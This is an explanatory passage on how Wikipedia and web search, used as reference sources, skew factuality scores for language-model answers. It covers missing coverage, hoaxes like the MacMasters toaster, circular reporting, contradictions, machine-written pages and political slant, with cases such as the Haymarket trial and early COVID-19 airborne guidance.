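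Fact counts are similarly uneven across languages. *FactNet* (2026) describes a collection of fact records drawn from Wikidata and Wikipedia in 316 languages. The 71 languages with at least 100,000 Wikipedia articles account for 84.3% of the records, and the 151 with fewer than 10,000 articles account for 2.9%. On average, a language in the first group has about 60 times as many records as one in the second. The records include only facts that software could extract, so weaker extraction tools for small languages may exaggerate the difference.

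The best-known gender gap in Wikipedia is in the number of articles, with only about a fifth of English Wikipedia's biographies being about women. The pages women do have could still be as long and complete as men's. The gap most likely affects FActScore by changing who appears in the test. Min and colleagues balanced their sample by region and prominence but not by gender, so a random draw from Wikipedia would give them mostly men.

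Some articles are missing partly because of Wikipedia's notability rule. A subject generally qualifies for its own article if reliable, independent sources have covered it in some depth. The rule is useful because nobody could check an article without such sources. But it also makes Wikipedia's coverage reflect newspapers' and publishers' choices about whom to cover. People the press ignored in their lifetimes are hard to add later, however much they achieved.

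Editors can also misjudge whether the coverage is sufficient. In May 2018, a volunteer rejected a draft about the Canadian physicist Donna Strickland because its references didn't show that she qualified for an article. She won a share of the Nobel Prize in Physics that October, and a page about her appeared the same day. A scorer using a September copy of Wikipedia would have had no page to check her biography against.

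Wikipedia's notability rule determines who gets a page, but it doesn't apply to each fact on the page, which instead needs a published source that readers can check. Hibo Wardere has a page, and her honour would probably meet the sourcing requirement, since a local newspaper covered the ceremony. The page doesn't mention the honour because no editor has added it.

### How far web search closes the gap

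Web search can help with both missing pages and missing facts. In *WildHallucinations*, Zhao, Goyal and colleagues (2024) built a test around subjects that people had raised with chatbots. From the English messages in a collection of a million conversations, they extracted names of subjects ranging from Nigeria and the Vietnam War to a driving school and a podcast. They ran one Google search for each name and used the readable pages among the top ten results as the reference source.

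About 52% of the 7,917 subjects had no Wikipedia page. That may be a slight overestimate, because some subjects may have had a page that didn't appear in the collected results. Still, a scorer that used only Wikipedia would have had no page to check claims against for thousands of subjects that real users mentioned. According to Zhao, Goyal and colleagues, Wikipedia covered science and history best, and newer or more niche subjects less well.

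Fifteen models each wrote a paragraph about every subject, and the researchers scored the paragraphs with FActScore's method. Average factual precision ranged from 75% to 93%. The models consistently did worse on subjects without Wikipedia pages, even though the scorer used the wider web. All the models are now old, but this result is still relevant to the two causes of low scores.

Zhao, Goyal and colleagues interpret this as more hallucination, which is plausible, since Wikipedia is common training material and the training data may have contained little else about these subjects. But these subjects probably also had fewer or less informative web pages, so more of the models' true claims would have failed the check. Checking claims against web search results instead of Wikipedia therefore still doesn't show whether a model lacks knowledge of a subject or the source covers it thinly.

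They also removed the hardest cases, which were subjects with no usable web page left and names with more than one meaning. Both steps make the scoring more reliable, but obscure people are more likely than famous ones to have no web pages or to share a name with someone better known. The test therefore shows how well web search works for subjects the web covers.

More recent work also counted subjects that had no pages. Saeed and Razniewski had GPT-5-mini write an encyclopedia, then took a random sample of its subjects. They found usable pages for 77.9% of the sample through web search, compared with 56.7% on Wikipedia. Web search still left more than a fifth of the subjects without evidence, including any that the model invented.

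Using web search instead of Wikipedia as the reference may even widen the relative gap between languages. English Wikipedia has about 42 times as many articles as Hindi Wikipedia, but English makes up about 260 times as much of Common Crawl as Hindi does. For English and Swahili, the ratio is about 85 to 1 in Wikipedia and about 5,800 to 1 in Common Crawl. The web surely has more Hindi and Swahili text than the two Wikipedias, so a search can still find additional facts, but it adds far more for English. These ratios are only a rough guide because Common Crawl isn't the same as Google's index.

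### Books, paywalls and unwritten knowledge

Much specialist knowledge is in sources that a scorer can't open. Zhao, Goyal and colleagues excluded paywalled pages from their reference source. This kind of exclusion affects some fields more than others. News about a large software company is mostly free, whereas a detail about a rare disease may appear only in a paywalled journal article. The abstract is usually free, so a scorer can often confirm the main result but not the dosage or the number of patients.

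HalluHard tries to solve this by reading full texts and PDFs, but it can only read those it can retrieve. Fan and colleagues limited their medical questions to existing guidelines, which they collected from online PDFs, so that the scorer could verify the citations. They also treat a citation as a hallucination if the scorer can't locate the source. That rule is sensible for recent research papers, since almost every real one leaves some trace online. It would be riskier for a parish history or an unpublished archive catalogue, which may be real even if the search finds nothing.

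Min and colleagues found Wardere's memoir in Google Books but not in Wikipedia. They only needed to confirm that the book existed, and a catalogue entry is enough for that. To confirm a model's correct description of an event in a later chapter, a scorer would need the text of that chapter, but Google Books often shows only a few pages of a book still in copyright.

Oral knowledge is even harder to check against these sources. Everyone in a village may agree on who founded its school, but neither Wikipedia nor Google can supply evidence until someone publishes it. If a model learned this fact from a private conversation or a recording in its training data and repeated it in an answer, every scorer described so far would most likely mark the claim unsupported.

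## False claims that the source supports

Reference sources also contain false statements, and a model that repeats one gets the same credit as for a true claim. These errors raise f, the chance that a false claim passes. They can also lower t, the chance that a true claim passes, because a wrong date on a page counts against a correct answer.

### An inventor who never existed

For about ten years, English Wikipedia credited the electric toaster to Alan MacMasters, a fictitious Scottish scientist. The BBC's *Alan MacMasters* traced the story to a university lecture in February 2012. The lecturer warned students against using Wikipedia as a source and mentioned a friend who had named himself on the site as the toaster's inventor. A student called Alex then replaced the friend's name with that of the classmate sitting next to him, the real Alan MacMasters, and wrote that the toaster was invented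 in Edinburgh in 1893. A year later, Alex wrote a separate article about the supposed inventor and illustrated it with an edited photo of himself.

Suppose that a model had written this in 2021:

> Alan MacMasters was a Scottish inventor. He invented the electric toaster in Edinburgh in 1893.

The answer splits into five claims: MacMasters was Scottish, he was an inventor, he invented the electric toaster, he did so in Edinburgh, and he did so in 1893. A scorer like FActScore, using a copy of Wikipedia from that year, would most likely have found support for all five and given the answer 100%. MacMasters could even have been one of the test subjects, since he had a Wikipedia page. (The copy that Min and colleagues used dates from after editors had removed the article.)

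Web search would hardly have helped. Before the hoax came to light, the Daily Mirror, more than a dozen books and a Scottish government website had repeated the story. VeriScore uses the claims themselves as search queries, so it would have retrieved mostly pages that mention MacMasters, written by people who believed the story. Accurate histories of the toaster don't mention him, so they don't directly contradict the claims.

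Even a verifier with access to the real history might not have detected a conflict. Several experts told the BBC that Frank Shailor filed the first patent for a commercially successful toaster in 1909, on behalf of General Electric. Alex had written that MacMasters's toaster was a commercial failure, so both accounts could be true.

In July 2022, a 15-year-old in Kent noticed that the photo looked edited and posted about it online. Wikipedia editors soon nominated the article for deletion. A search today will probably find mostly articles about the hoax, so the same five claims would now fail.

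### Several pages, one source

Alex kept adding details to the article, such as MacMasters's supposed work on lighting for the London Underground. When other publications repeated his inventions, he cited them on Wikipedia as evidence. Heather Ford, a researcher at the University of Technology Sydney, described this to the BBC as "circular referencing". It is also known as circular reporting or citogenesis, and Input's *A long-running Wikipedia hoax and the problem of circular reporting* describes the usual steps:

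1. Someone adds a false statement to Wikipedia without a citation.
2. A journalist uses the statement in an article.
3. A Wikipedia editor cites the journalist's article as the source of the statement.

A scorer that finds both the Wikipedia page and the newspaper article has two pages that agree, but the information in both came from one person.

Several pages that make the same claim are stronger evidence for it if their authors researched it independently than if they copied one another. Suppose, for illustration, that a page is six times as likely to contain a claim if the claim is true as if it is false, and that the claim starts with a 50% chance of being true. One page raises that chance to 86%. Three pages whose authors each researched the question separately multiply the odds by 6 × 6 × 6 = 216, which raises the chance to 99.5%. If two of the authors copied the third, the chance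 stays at 86%.

VeriScore doesn't check whether its search results depend on each other, and snippets seldom show where an author got a fact. Opening the pages would help when an author names Wikipedia as the source, but many authors don't.

Nobody knows how common circular reporting is, because successful cases go unnoticed. Input gives another example, a Wikipedia article about an Aboriginal Australian god called Jar'Edo Wens. Someone, possibly named Jared Owens, had made him up. The article lasted about a decade before a volunteer caught the hoax in 2015, and by then several published books had discussed the god.

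Most vandalism on Wikipedia is crude, and volunteers constantly remove it. A scorer is therefore unlikely to encounter many outright hoaxes, at least on well-read pages. Ordinary mistakes are more common.

### How much of Wikipedia has evidence behind it

Walden, Ricci and colleagues (2025), in *How Grounded is Wikipedia?*, measured how well Wikipedia's statements match their own evidence. The researchers, from Johns Hopkins University, collected the English Wikipedia biographies of 1,485 people, including everyone in the FActScore study. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, split the text into claims and compared them with evidence in two ways:

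- **Opening section:** The model compared each claim in the article's lead with the rest of the article, because Wikipedia's guidelines treat the lead as a summary.
- **Body:** The model compared each claim in a sentence that carried a citation with the text of the cited source.

For each claim, the model picked up to three sentences of evidence and gave a rating between −1 (refuted) and 1 (fully supported). The researchers counted claims rated zero or below as unsupported. By this measure, 19.3% of lead claims had no support in the body, and 26.5% of body claims had no support in their cited sources. Both figures seem to come from a subset of 256 articles.

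A claim counted as unsupported in these figures may still be true, because the researchers could only use sources that anyone can read online. That excluded paywalled articles and printed books, which many of the biographies rely on heavily and which Walden and colleagues describe as "clearly legitimate". Unsupported claims in the lead often gave dates and places of birth and death, which editors tend to put in the opening sentence and not repeat later in the article.

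The labels are also uncertain. Before the main run, three of the researchers labelled 160 body claims, with two people judging each one. Their agreement on whether the source supported a claim was moderate, at 54 on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance. Adding GPT-4o-mini's labels raised it to 65. The model therefore seems about as consistent as the researchers, though they had tuned its instructions on the same 160 claims, which inflates the score.

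The study in effect applies FActScore's rule to Wikipedia. When the cited sources are the reference and claims they don't mention count as failures, Wikipedia's cited claims score 73.5%. Few people would conclude that the other 26.5% are fabricated, and the same caution applies when a chatbot gets a similar score against Wikipedia.

The more worrying result for a scorer is that, for 82% of lead claims, the matching sentences in the body had no citation of their own. Some of these sentences surely have a source, since editors often put a single citation at the end of a paragraph. But FActScore checks only the Wikipedia text and gives full credit whether or not that text has a source. A citation doesn't guarantee that a claim is true, either. Some of Alex's additions could have passed the Johns Hopkins check, because he cited publications that had repeated them.

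### When Wikipedia contradicts itself

Min and colleagues assumed that the source doesn't conflict with itself because they considered Wikipedia "reasonably self-consistent". The only inconsistency in their sample was about the awards for *Kick*. Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues tested the assumption directly in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (2025).

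The researchers, from Stanford University, call a fact inconsistent if anything elsewhere in Wikipedia contradicts it. Checking this by hand is very slow, because the contradiction could be in any of millions of articles. They built a program called CLAIRE to do the searching:

1. CLAIRE takes one fact from Wikipedia and writes a search query.
2. It reads 15 passages from across the encyclopedia and decides what to search for next, for up to ten steps in all.
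3. Along the way, it can look up how people with similar names differ, or ask a language model to explain a technical term.
4. It rates how likely the fact is to conflict with the passages, and a person checks the facts it flags.

Semnani and colleagues ran CLAIRE on 700 randomly chosen facts from a copy of English Wikipedia dated 1 November 2024. CLAIRE flagged 44 facts, and human checkers confirmed that 23 of them, or 3.3% of the sample, were inconsistent. The 99% confidence interval is 1.6% to 5.0%, which accounts only for sampling error. The true rate is probably higher, because nobody looked for contradictions that CLAIRE had missed.

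The published rates by subject include 17.7% for history and 5.6% for mathematics. These rates deserve little weight because they are hard to reconcile with the overall rate of 3.3%, and because 700 facts leave few for each subject.

A contradiction shows that at least one of two statements is wrong, but not which one. If the sampled fact is the wrong one half the time, slightly under 2% of Wikipedia's facts are both false and contradicted elsewhere. This estimate excludes false statements that nothing contradicts. The MacMasters hoax would probably have passed a check for contradictions, because Alex had made the articles about toasters and the inventor consistent with each other.

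In one confirmed contradiction, Wikipedia's article on the architect Oscar Niemeyer said that another architect, Lúcio Costa, was 29 in 1936, while Costa's own article said he was born on 27 February 1902, which makes him 34. FActScore's software checks a biography only against its subject's Wikipedia page, so the claim that Costa was 29 in 1936 would count as supported in a biography of Niemeyer but should fail in a biography of Costa. A scorer that searches all of Wikipedia could find either page, and its verdict would depend on which one the retriever ranked higher.

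The researchers also built a larger dataset, WikiCollide, from about 50,000 articles that Wikipedia's editors consider especially important. It contains 331 confirmed contradictions, and 55% of them concern numbers. In 23%, the two numbers, often years, differ by only one.

The checkers were fairly lenient. When one article converted the 5-cent subway fare of 1904 to $2 in 2023 money and another converted it to $1.70, the checkers accepted the difference as possible rounding. Even with CLAIRE's evidence, the outside annotators took an average of six and a half minutes per fact. The FActScore annotators had about 15 seconds per claim, so they could hardly have noticed most contradictions between articles.

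The same problem affects datasets that researchers use to test verifiers. FEVEROUS is a successor to FEVER that adds evidence from tables. Semnani and colleagues estimate that other parts of Wikipedia contradict 7.3% of the claims that FEVEROUS annotators labelled as supported. In one case, an article gave 1515 as the year François de Bourbon-Montpensier received the title of Duke of Châtellerault, but a table elsewhere dated the title's creation 23 years earlier. An annotator who found the table first could have labelled the claim refuted. Semnani and colleagues also found contradictions for 4.0% of the answers in AmbigQA, a set of questions meant to have one correct answer each.

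When a verifier finds an article that contradicts a claim labeled as supported, a test like FEVEROUS marks the verifier's answer wrong because it disagrees with the label. Small differences between good verifiers' scores on such tests may therefore reflect which article each one happened to read.

For most models, contradictions and errors of a few percent in the source matter less than facts missing from it, which lowered scores far more on Amatya and colleagues' biographies. But source errors matter more for accurate models, because a model that corrected Wikipedia's mistakes would score lower than one that copied them.

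### Machine-written pages in search results

Language models now write a sizeable share of the web that scorers search. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl and estimated that about 24% of crawlable pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, compared with almost none before 2022. Software for detecting such text makes many mistakes, so the researchers corrected for its error rates using older pages and labelled examples.

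The share ranged from 11.6% on the most central websites, those that other well-connected sites link to, to 27.5% on the least central, which are mainly small businesses, local organisations and personal sites. This matters for scoring because web search adds the most beyond Wikipedia on obscure subjects, and the extra pages about them probably come disproportionately from the least central sites.

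A crawl includes many pages that no search would show. In *DeGenTWeb*, He and Govindan (2026) sent 10,000 how-to questions to Bing in 2025. Judging from 15 pages per site, they classified a site as machine-written if language models wrote most of its informative text. Of the sites they could classify, 13.6% were machine-written, and 43.8% of the searches had at least one such site in the top ten results. Bing ranked these sites only slightly lower than others.

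Scorers usually send claims to Google rather than how-to questions to Bing, so their exposure may differ. The figures are also lower bounds, because the detector misses text from newer models. He and Govindan's method detected none of the 67 websites they generated with an updated commercial tool in September 2026.

Their work also shows that pages that agree can have the same owner. One group of 18 machine-written sites shared an advertising account and had published a total of more than 290,000 posts. Each site credited all its articles to a single fictitious author. Another 32 sites ran on identical code. A checker that counts matching pages would treat such sites as separate sources.

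In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to four chatbots that search the web. About 16% of the cited sources they could read appeared to be AI-generated. The share was highest for Copilot (27.8%) and lowest for ChatGPT (7.3%). Almost all of the sources that appeared AI-generated came from outside the 25 most-cited websites. The true shares may be higher, because their AI-text detector missed nearly a third of 105 articles from sites that journalists and experts had identified as publishing AI-generated text.

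A chatbot can take a claim from a machine-written page, and a scorer that searches for the claim can find the same page and mark the claim as supported. This is the same circularity as with PerplexityAI and Wikipedia, but with weaker sources.

None of these three studies measured how many of the machine-written pages were false, and much of their text may be accurate. Either way, it is a mistake to count the pages as independent sources. If a model tends to make up a particular plausible detail, site owners who ask it similar questions can publish that detail without seeing each other's pages. A careful reader could trace the MacMasters hoax back to Wikipedia through citations, but would have no citations to follow from these pages to the model.

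If a model's text is widespread on the web, a scorer might also find more support there for the model's mistakes. Suppose 25% of a model's claims are false and the chance of a false claim passing rises from 2% to 10%. The model's score then rises by two percentage points, although its answers are no better. Nobody seems to have measured this effect for factuality scores. But two model-written encyclopedias, Saeed and Razniewski's and Grokipedia, are already public, and a scorer that doesn't exclude such sites could check a model against its own output.

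### Machine-written text in Wikipedia

Wikipedia has more protection than the open web because its editors look for machine-written text and remove it. *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (2024) estimated that 4.36% of 2,909 English articles created in August 2024 contained significant AI-generated text. Only 45 articles (1.5%) were flagged by both of the study's detectors. The flagged articles had fewer references and fewer links to other articles than other new articles did, so fewer readers would probably see their mistakes. The sample included only new articles, so the share across all of Wikipedia was surely much lower.

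According to *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (2026), a study of Korean Wikipedia, the English edition has since tightened its rules and now allows AI-written text only under narrow conditions. Its editors have organised a cleanup project and can quickly delete pages that a model wrote and nobody reviewed.

Editors also put warning tags on pages they suspect of containing machine-written text, but the number of tags is a poor measure of how much of it there is. *Contextuality and Contradictions* (2026) analysed the tags up to September 2026 and found that three of the 797 editors who had placed any were responsible for 70% of them. A sudden rise in tags could simply mean that one of those three spent more time tagging.

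Some smaller Wikipedia editions had large amounts of automatically generated text long before chatbots. *Machines in the Margins* (Reeves and Simperl, 2025) reports that software generated over half of the articles in the Serbo-Croatian and Vietnamese editions. In the Egyptian Arabic edition, a single user generated more than a million articles, whose quality is disputed.

Programs that write Wikipedia articles usually fill templates from a database and don't invent details the way a language model can. But if the database has the wrong population for a town, the same mistake can appear in the articles on the town, its district and its province. A scorer that checks Vietnamese answers against Vietnamese Wikipedia could then find three articles that support the wrong figure, all based on one faulty record.

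## Disputed questions and the slant of the source

When an encyclopedia has a date wrong, a better source can settle the matter. But informed people can read the same records and still disagree about whether a trial was fair, so anyone writing about it has to choose which facts to include and how to word them. If those choices consistently favour one side, the source has a slant, which can reach a factuality score in three ways:

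1. The source includes one side's facts and omits the other's, so true claims that help the neglected side count as unsupported.
2. The source states a contested judgement as fact, so answers that repeat the judgement gain credit and answers that deny it lose credit.
3. The source's rules on reliability exclude some publications, so a claim that appears only in those publications can't earn support.

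The effect of omission is easy to calculate. Suppose every claim in an answer is true, and a share s of the claims helps side A while the rest help side B. If true claims pass with probability t_A for side A and t_B for side B, then

expected score = s·t_A + (1 − s)·t_B

With t_A at 90% and t_B at 50%, an answer that gives only side A's facts scores 90%, an evenly balanced answer scores 70%, and one that gives only side B's facts scores 50%. All three answers are entirely true, but the one that leans the same way as the source scores highest.

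### Verifiability and due weight

Wikipedia's verifiability policy limits articles to information that a reliable source has already published. Editors who are certain of a fact still can't add it until such a source exists. An earlier version of the policy expressed this as "verifiability, not truth".

The policy treats peer-reviewed work as usually the most reliable source for history, medicine and science. It also accepts textbooks, books from respected publishers and reputable newspapers. It mostly rules out personal blogs, with an exception for established experts. Editors should rely mainly on secondary sources, such as a historian's book about a trial, rather than primary ones, such as the transcript. They should also be especially cautious about claims that contradict the prevailing view in a field.

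When reliable sources disagree, Wikipedia editors must give each view space roughly in proportion to its prominence in those sources. They can leave out the views of tiny minorities, except in articles about those views. An article that follows these rules is a record of what published sources say. Wikipedia is FActScore's only source, but Wikipedia's own policy forbids editors to cite it because anyone can edit it.

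When an article follows due weight and reports that Smith argues one thing and Jones the opposite, it's unclear whether the article supports either claim. VeriScore would leave both undecided, while FActScore's verdicts would depend on which passage the retriever found. A worse article that stated Smith's view as fact would produce much more consistent verdicts.

### The Haymarket trial

On 4 May 1886, someone threw a bomb at police who were breaking up a labour rally in Haymarket Square, Chicago. A jury convicted eight anarchists of conspiracy, and the state hanged four of them. In 1893 the governor of Illinois pardoned the three who were still alive. Most historians consider the trial a miscarriage of justice.

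Timothy Messer-Kruse (2012), in *The “Undue Weight” of Truth on Wikipedia*, described his attempts to correct Wikipedia's account of the trial. He was a historian at Bowling Green State University in Ohio and had studied the case for ten years. The article stated that the prosecution "did not offer evidence connecting any of the defendants with the bombing". The trial records showed otherwise:

- The court heard 118 witnesses, some of whom described secret meetings to plan attacks on police stations.
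- Chemists testified that a bomb from one anarchist's home resembled shrapnel from a dead policeman's body.
- One defendant's lawyers admitted that he had spent the afternoon before the rally making bombs.

Bowling Green State University's *Wikipedia experience sparks national debate* (2012) dates Messer-Kruse's first attempt to edit the Wikipedia article to 2009. He deleted the sentence and explained why, but an editor restored it within minutes and asked for reliable sources. He says he had already cited testimony on the Library of Congress website and one of his own peer-reviewed articles. An editor told him not to replace what most sources said with a minority view.

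When he tried again, editors told him that primary documents weren't enough and he needed published books. One explained that if most reliable secondary sources repeated a flawed account, Wikipedia would repeat it too. Editors reversed his next change as "possible vandalism", but they added the word "credible" to the article's claim that the prosecution "did not offer credible evidence". In 2011, after his book on the trial came out, he made another small edit, which was removed after five minutes.

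*Scholars and spin doctors contend with the emergent wikiorder* (Skomorokh, 2012) covered the dispute for the Signpost, Wikipedia's volunteer-written newspaper. Editors who commented on the piece disagreed about who was at fault. One found that Messer-Kruse had tried to cite a blog, but thought the objection about undue weight might have gone too far, since the Wikipedia article had room for more information. Another counted about a dozen edits by Messer-Kruse in 2009 and a dozen more in 2011, and thought he had given up too easily. A third had trouble matching his story to the site's edit history.

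The article had attributed most of the police deaths to friendly fire, and Messer-Kruse had removed that phrase. One editor defended the removal, writing that no published source made the claim, but the historian Paul Avrich had made it. Wikipedia now attributes the claim to Avrich and gives Messer-Kruse's opposing view next to it, which is how the due weight rule is meant to work.

The original sentence about the trial was plainly false, because the prosecution did offer evidence. Adding "credible" turned it into a judgement about the quality of the evidence, which historians can dispute. Even Messer-Kruse, in NPR's *Truth And The World Of Wikipedia Gatekeepers* (2012), conceded that a modern court might not find the evidence strong enough to convict.

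The table shows how a careful verifier would probably judge three claims. The judgments for the first two versions apply to a verifier that reads only the disputed sentence.

| Claim | Original sentence | Sentence with "credible" | Current article |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prosecution offered no evidence linking any defendant to the bombing | supported | undecided | refuted |
| The prosecution offered no credible evidence linking any defendant to the bombing | supported | supported | depends on the passage |
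| The prosecution offered chemical evidence linking a defendant to the bombing | refuted | undecided | supported |

The verdicts on the first and third claims reverse, although the facts of the 1886 trial did not change. In 2009, a model could have lost a point for correctly describing the chemical evidence and gained one for denying that any evidence existed.

### The case for waiting

Messer-Kruse asked an editor how a correct minority source could ever prevail against a mistaken majority. He had written two books and a couple of articles on Haymarket, equal to about 0.3% of the 1,530 entries in the latest bibliography on the subject. Wikipedia's due-weight policy doesn't depend on a simple count of titles, but a historian who overturns an old account will nearly always start in a small minority.

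Andrew Lih, who wrote a history of Wikipedia, defended the policy on NPR. He argued that most editors aren't historians and shouldn't be the ones to interpret court records. He also said that Messer-Kruse's book had only been out since August 2011 and other scholars needed time to assess it. Messer-Kruse replied that he had been publishing on the subject since 2003, and that academic encyclopedias had already commissioned articles from him that included some of his research.

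Lih's argument is strong because editors can't easily tell a real expert from a confident crank. Suppose 100 people try to overturn established accounts and five of them are right. If editors make all 100 wait for other scholars to agree, Wikipedia avoids 95 mistakes and is late with five corrections. That is a good trade for an encyclopedia. But a scorer that uses the encyclopedia will penalise a model for giving any of the five corrections early, just as it would for repeating one of the 95 mistakes.

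Steven Walling of the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that supports Wikipedia, told NPR that when sources seriously disagree, the article should describe the debate instead of trying to settle it. Editors made many changes to the article in the two weeks after the essay appeared and added Messer-Kruse's book to its reading list. He pointed out that few people could get an article changed by campaigning outside Wikipedia. An error that no professor writes about in the national press could last much longer.

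The article now presents Messer-Kruse's argument, that the trial was fair by the standards of its time, as a challenge to the consensus. It still states, without attributing the view to anyone, that the trial took place amid extreme prejudice against the defendants. If a model repeated Messer-Kruse's claim, a scorer would probably reject it. Most historians would agree with the rejection, but it would reflect their judgement of the trial rather than a simple fact such as a date.

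### Airborne COVID-19

Official guidance can also lag behind the evidence. On 28 March 2020, the World Health Organization (WHO) posted on social media: "FACT: #COVID19 is NOT airborne." It said the virus spread mainly through contact and through droplets, which soon fall to the ground. It made an exception for certain medical procedures that can put the virus into the air.

There was already some evidence for airborne spread. Earlier that month, the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published a laboratory experiment in which the virus survived for three hours in aerosols, particles small enough to float. In July, 239 scientists backed an appeal to health authorities to take airborne spread seriously. The WHO then acknowledged that it couldn't rule out such spread in crowded, poorly ventilated rooms. It addressed airborne spread more clearly in its public guidance during 2021.

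Suppose a model had written in early April 2020 that people could catch COVID-19 from virus floating in the air of a room. VeriScore didn't exist yet, but under its rules the claim would probably have scored zero. If all the relevant snippets repeated the WHO's message, the verdict would have been "refuted." If one of them also described the aerosol experiment or quoted a dissenting scientist, the evidence would have conflicted and the verdict would have been "undecided," which also scores zero.

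A factuality score based on search results from April 2020 could easily have counted the claim that COVID-19 was not airborne as supported, and the claim that it was airborne as unsupported. A search in 2022 would probably have reversed both verdicts. Saving the 2020 results would have made the score repeatable but also preserved the mistake.

Some of the dispute was about vocabulary. Infection specialists often reserved "airborne" for diseases such as measles, which can spread over long distances, so a verifier could have found a contradiction where two experts were using the word differently. A model could also have written that the WHO did not consider the virus airborne. That claim was correct in April 2020, and a verifier would have marked it as supported, but it would have misled a reader deciding whether to open a window.

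Wikipedia probably wouldn't have helped, because its guideline for medical topics favours review articles and the positions of major health bodies. This is sensible because those bodies are usually more reliable than a single new experiment. A developer who wants a model to follow official health advice may accept the April 2020 verdicts, but should describe the score as agreement with official advice.

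### Measuring political slant in Wikipedia

Individual cases can't show whether Wikipedia leans in one direction overall. The best-known attempt to measure this is *Is Wikipedia Biased?* (2012) by the economists Shane Greenstein and Feng Zhu. They adapted a method from research on newspapers, comparing the language of each of about 28,000 Wikipedia articles on US politics with phrases favoured by one party in the US Congress. Republicans, for example, were more likely to say "death tax" and Democrats "estate tax".

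Wikipedia's older articles leaned Democratic on average. The overall average moved towards the centre over the site's first decade, mainly because newer articles leaned the other way, while most existing articles changed little.

A 2018 study compared nearly 4,000 pairs of articles from Wikipedia and *Encyclopædia Britannica*. Wikipedia's articles leaned more towards the Democrats, but the difference shrank as articles received more revisions. Because Wikipedia's articles were longer, the two encyclopedias differed little in bias per word. These results partly support Wikipedia's defenders, who expect many editors with different views to produce a more balanced article, though most articles don't attract many editors.

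The method defines neutral as halfway between two American parties, which isn't the same as accurate. If one party is right about a factual question, an accurate article may use more of that party's vocabulary and so appear slanted. Some phrases also reflect an article's subject more than its political slant.

In *Is Wikipedia Politically Biased?* (2024), a report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, David Rozado used a language model to rate the sentiment of Wikipedia passages that mentioned any of about 1,600 politically charged terms, mostly the names of public figures and organisations. Passages about right-leaning figures tended to be more negative. Rozado described the tendency as mild to moderate and found no evidence of it for British members of parliament or US think tanks.

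Negative passages may simply describe negative events. An article about a politician's fraud conviction should sound worse than one about a politician who won an award. Without an independent measure of how each person deserves to be described, the study can't separate unfair treatment from accurate reporting of bad news. The model that rated the passages may also have been politically biased.

In *Polarization and reliability of news sources in Wikipedia* (2024), Puyu Yang and Giovanni Colavizza found, using a dataset of nearly 30 million citations, that the news outlets Wikipedia cites lean moderately but consistently liberal. The lean remained after they allowed for ratings of each outlet's reliability, which suggests that it doesn't arise only because editors choose reliable outlets and more of those happen to be liberal. This is relevant to the effect of sourcing rules, though critics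 dispute the judgements behind the reliability ratings.

Together, the studies make it fairly likely that English Wikipedia's coverage of US politics has some left-of-centre lean, but they don't show how much that lean changes a factuality score. A passage can describe a senator coldly and still support a claim about when she took office, and a competent verifier should recognise that "death tax" means the estate tax. To measure the effect on scores, researchers would need to collect true claims that help each side and compare how often Wikipedia supports them. This would estimate t_A and t_B directly, which counts of phrases, tone and citations do not.

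### Political slant in search results

A scorer that uses web search depends on the search engine's ranking. For *Auditing Partisan Audience Bias within Google Search* (2018), Ronald Robertson and colleagues had 187 volunteers install a browser extension that collected their search results around the time of Donald Trump's first inauguration. The researchers rated each website by whether Democrats or Republicans were more likely to share its links on Twitter. Results near the bottom of the page leaned further left than those near the top, and the lean varied with the query.

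The number of search results a scorer reads could therefore affect the political mix of its evidence. But the ratings describe who shares a website, which is only a rough guide to what a particular page contains. A court's website might have a mostly Democratic audience and still publish accurate transcripts.

*The Economist* tested Google's news results in 2019. It used each outlet's audience size and trustworthiness ratings to predict how often the outlet should appear, and found no sign that Google favoured left-wing outlets beyond that prediction. Critics can reply that the ratings themselves may be biased. Yang and Colavizza's study has the same problem, because any measure of fair selection depends on someone's view of which outlets are reliable.

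Both search studies used the kinds of queries that people type, whereas VeriScore uses a whole claim as its query. A claim about the "death tax" may bring up more pages by people who use that name, who tend to oppose the tax. If two models made the same claim in different words, VeriScore could then check it against politically different evidence.

### Two opposite answers with the same score

Even a perfectly balanced source wouldn't make a factuality score sensitive to one-sided answers. Consider two invented answers to a request for a short account of the Haymarket trial. The first is sympathetic to the defendants:

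> Most of the jurors admitted prejudice against the defendants. The court refused to try the men separately. Only two of them were at the scene when the bomb exploded. The governor later pardoned the three survivors.

The second is sympathetic to the prosecution:

> Police found bombs in the home of Louis Lingg, one of the defendants. Chemical analysis linked those bombs to a fragment from a policeman's wound. Lingg's landlord identified him as a bomb-maker. The jury heard 118 witnesses.

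Wikipedia's current article supports every claim in both answers, so a perfect scorer would give each one 100%. Readers would probably think the defendants were innocent if they saw only the first answer, and guilty if they saw only the second.

Factual precision doesn't measure what an answer leaves out. F1@K doesn't solve this problem, because adding four more facts for the side an answer already favors raises the score as much as adding four for the other side.

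Saeed and Razniewski tested something similar while building LLMpedia, their collection of encyclopedias written from memory by language models. They instructed three models to write with a left-leaning, a conservative and a scientific-neutral persona in turn. The models also used the persona when planning articles and choosing which subjects to cover next. The main topics were the US civil rights movement, Dutch colonisation in Southeast Asia and, as a less political comparison, ancient Babylon. Each combination of model, topic and persona covered about 1,000 subjects, for a total of about 27,000 articles.

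The researchers measured framing by counting words from 24 lists, each associated with a particular perspective or theme. They compared pairs of personas on the same subjects, 30 for each combination. Of the 648 resulting comparisons, 37 showed a significant difference after a strict correction for multiple tests.

On Dutch colonisation, the left-leaning persona used 5.6 more words per 1,000 than the conservative persona about the experience of the colonised, such as "plunder" and "dispossession", while the conservative persona used 2.3 more per 1,000 about development. On civil rights, the left-leaning persona wrote more about grassroots organisers, and the conservative persona focused on established institutions. On Babylon, the personas did not differ significantly in their use of the contested political themes.

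Precision differed by at most 3.6 points between any two personas when the model and topic were the same. Saeed and Razniewski conclude that a persona changes what an article emphasises but not how often its claims are correct.

The word lists measure political slant only roughly. In the example article on the Malay people, the left-leaning version contained 13 words from the left-leaning list and the neutral version contained two, but the matches included "kinship", "customary law" and "rulers". Those words show a change of emphasis that isn't obviously left-wing.

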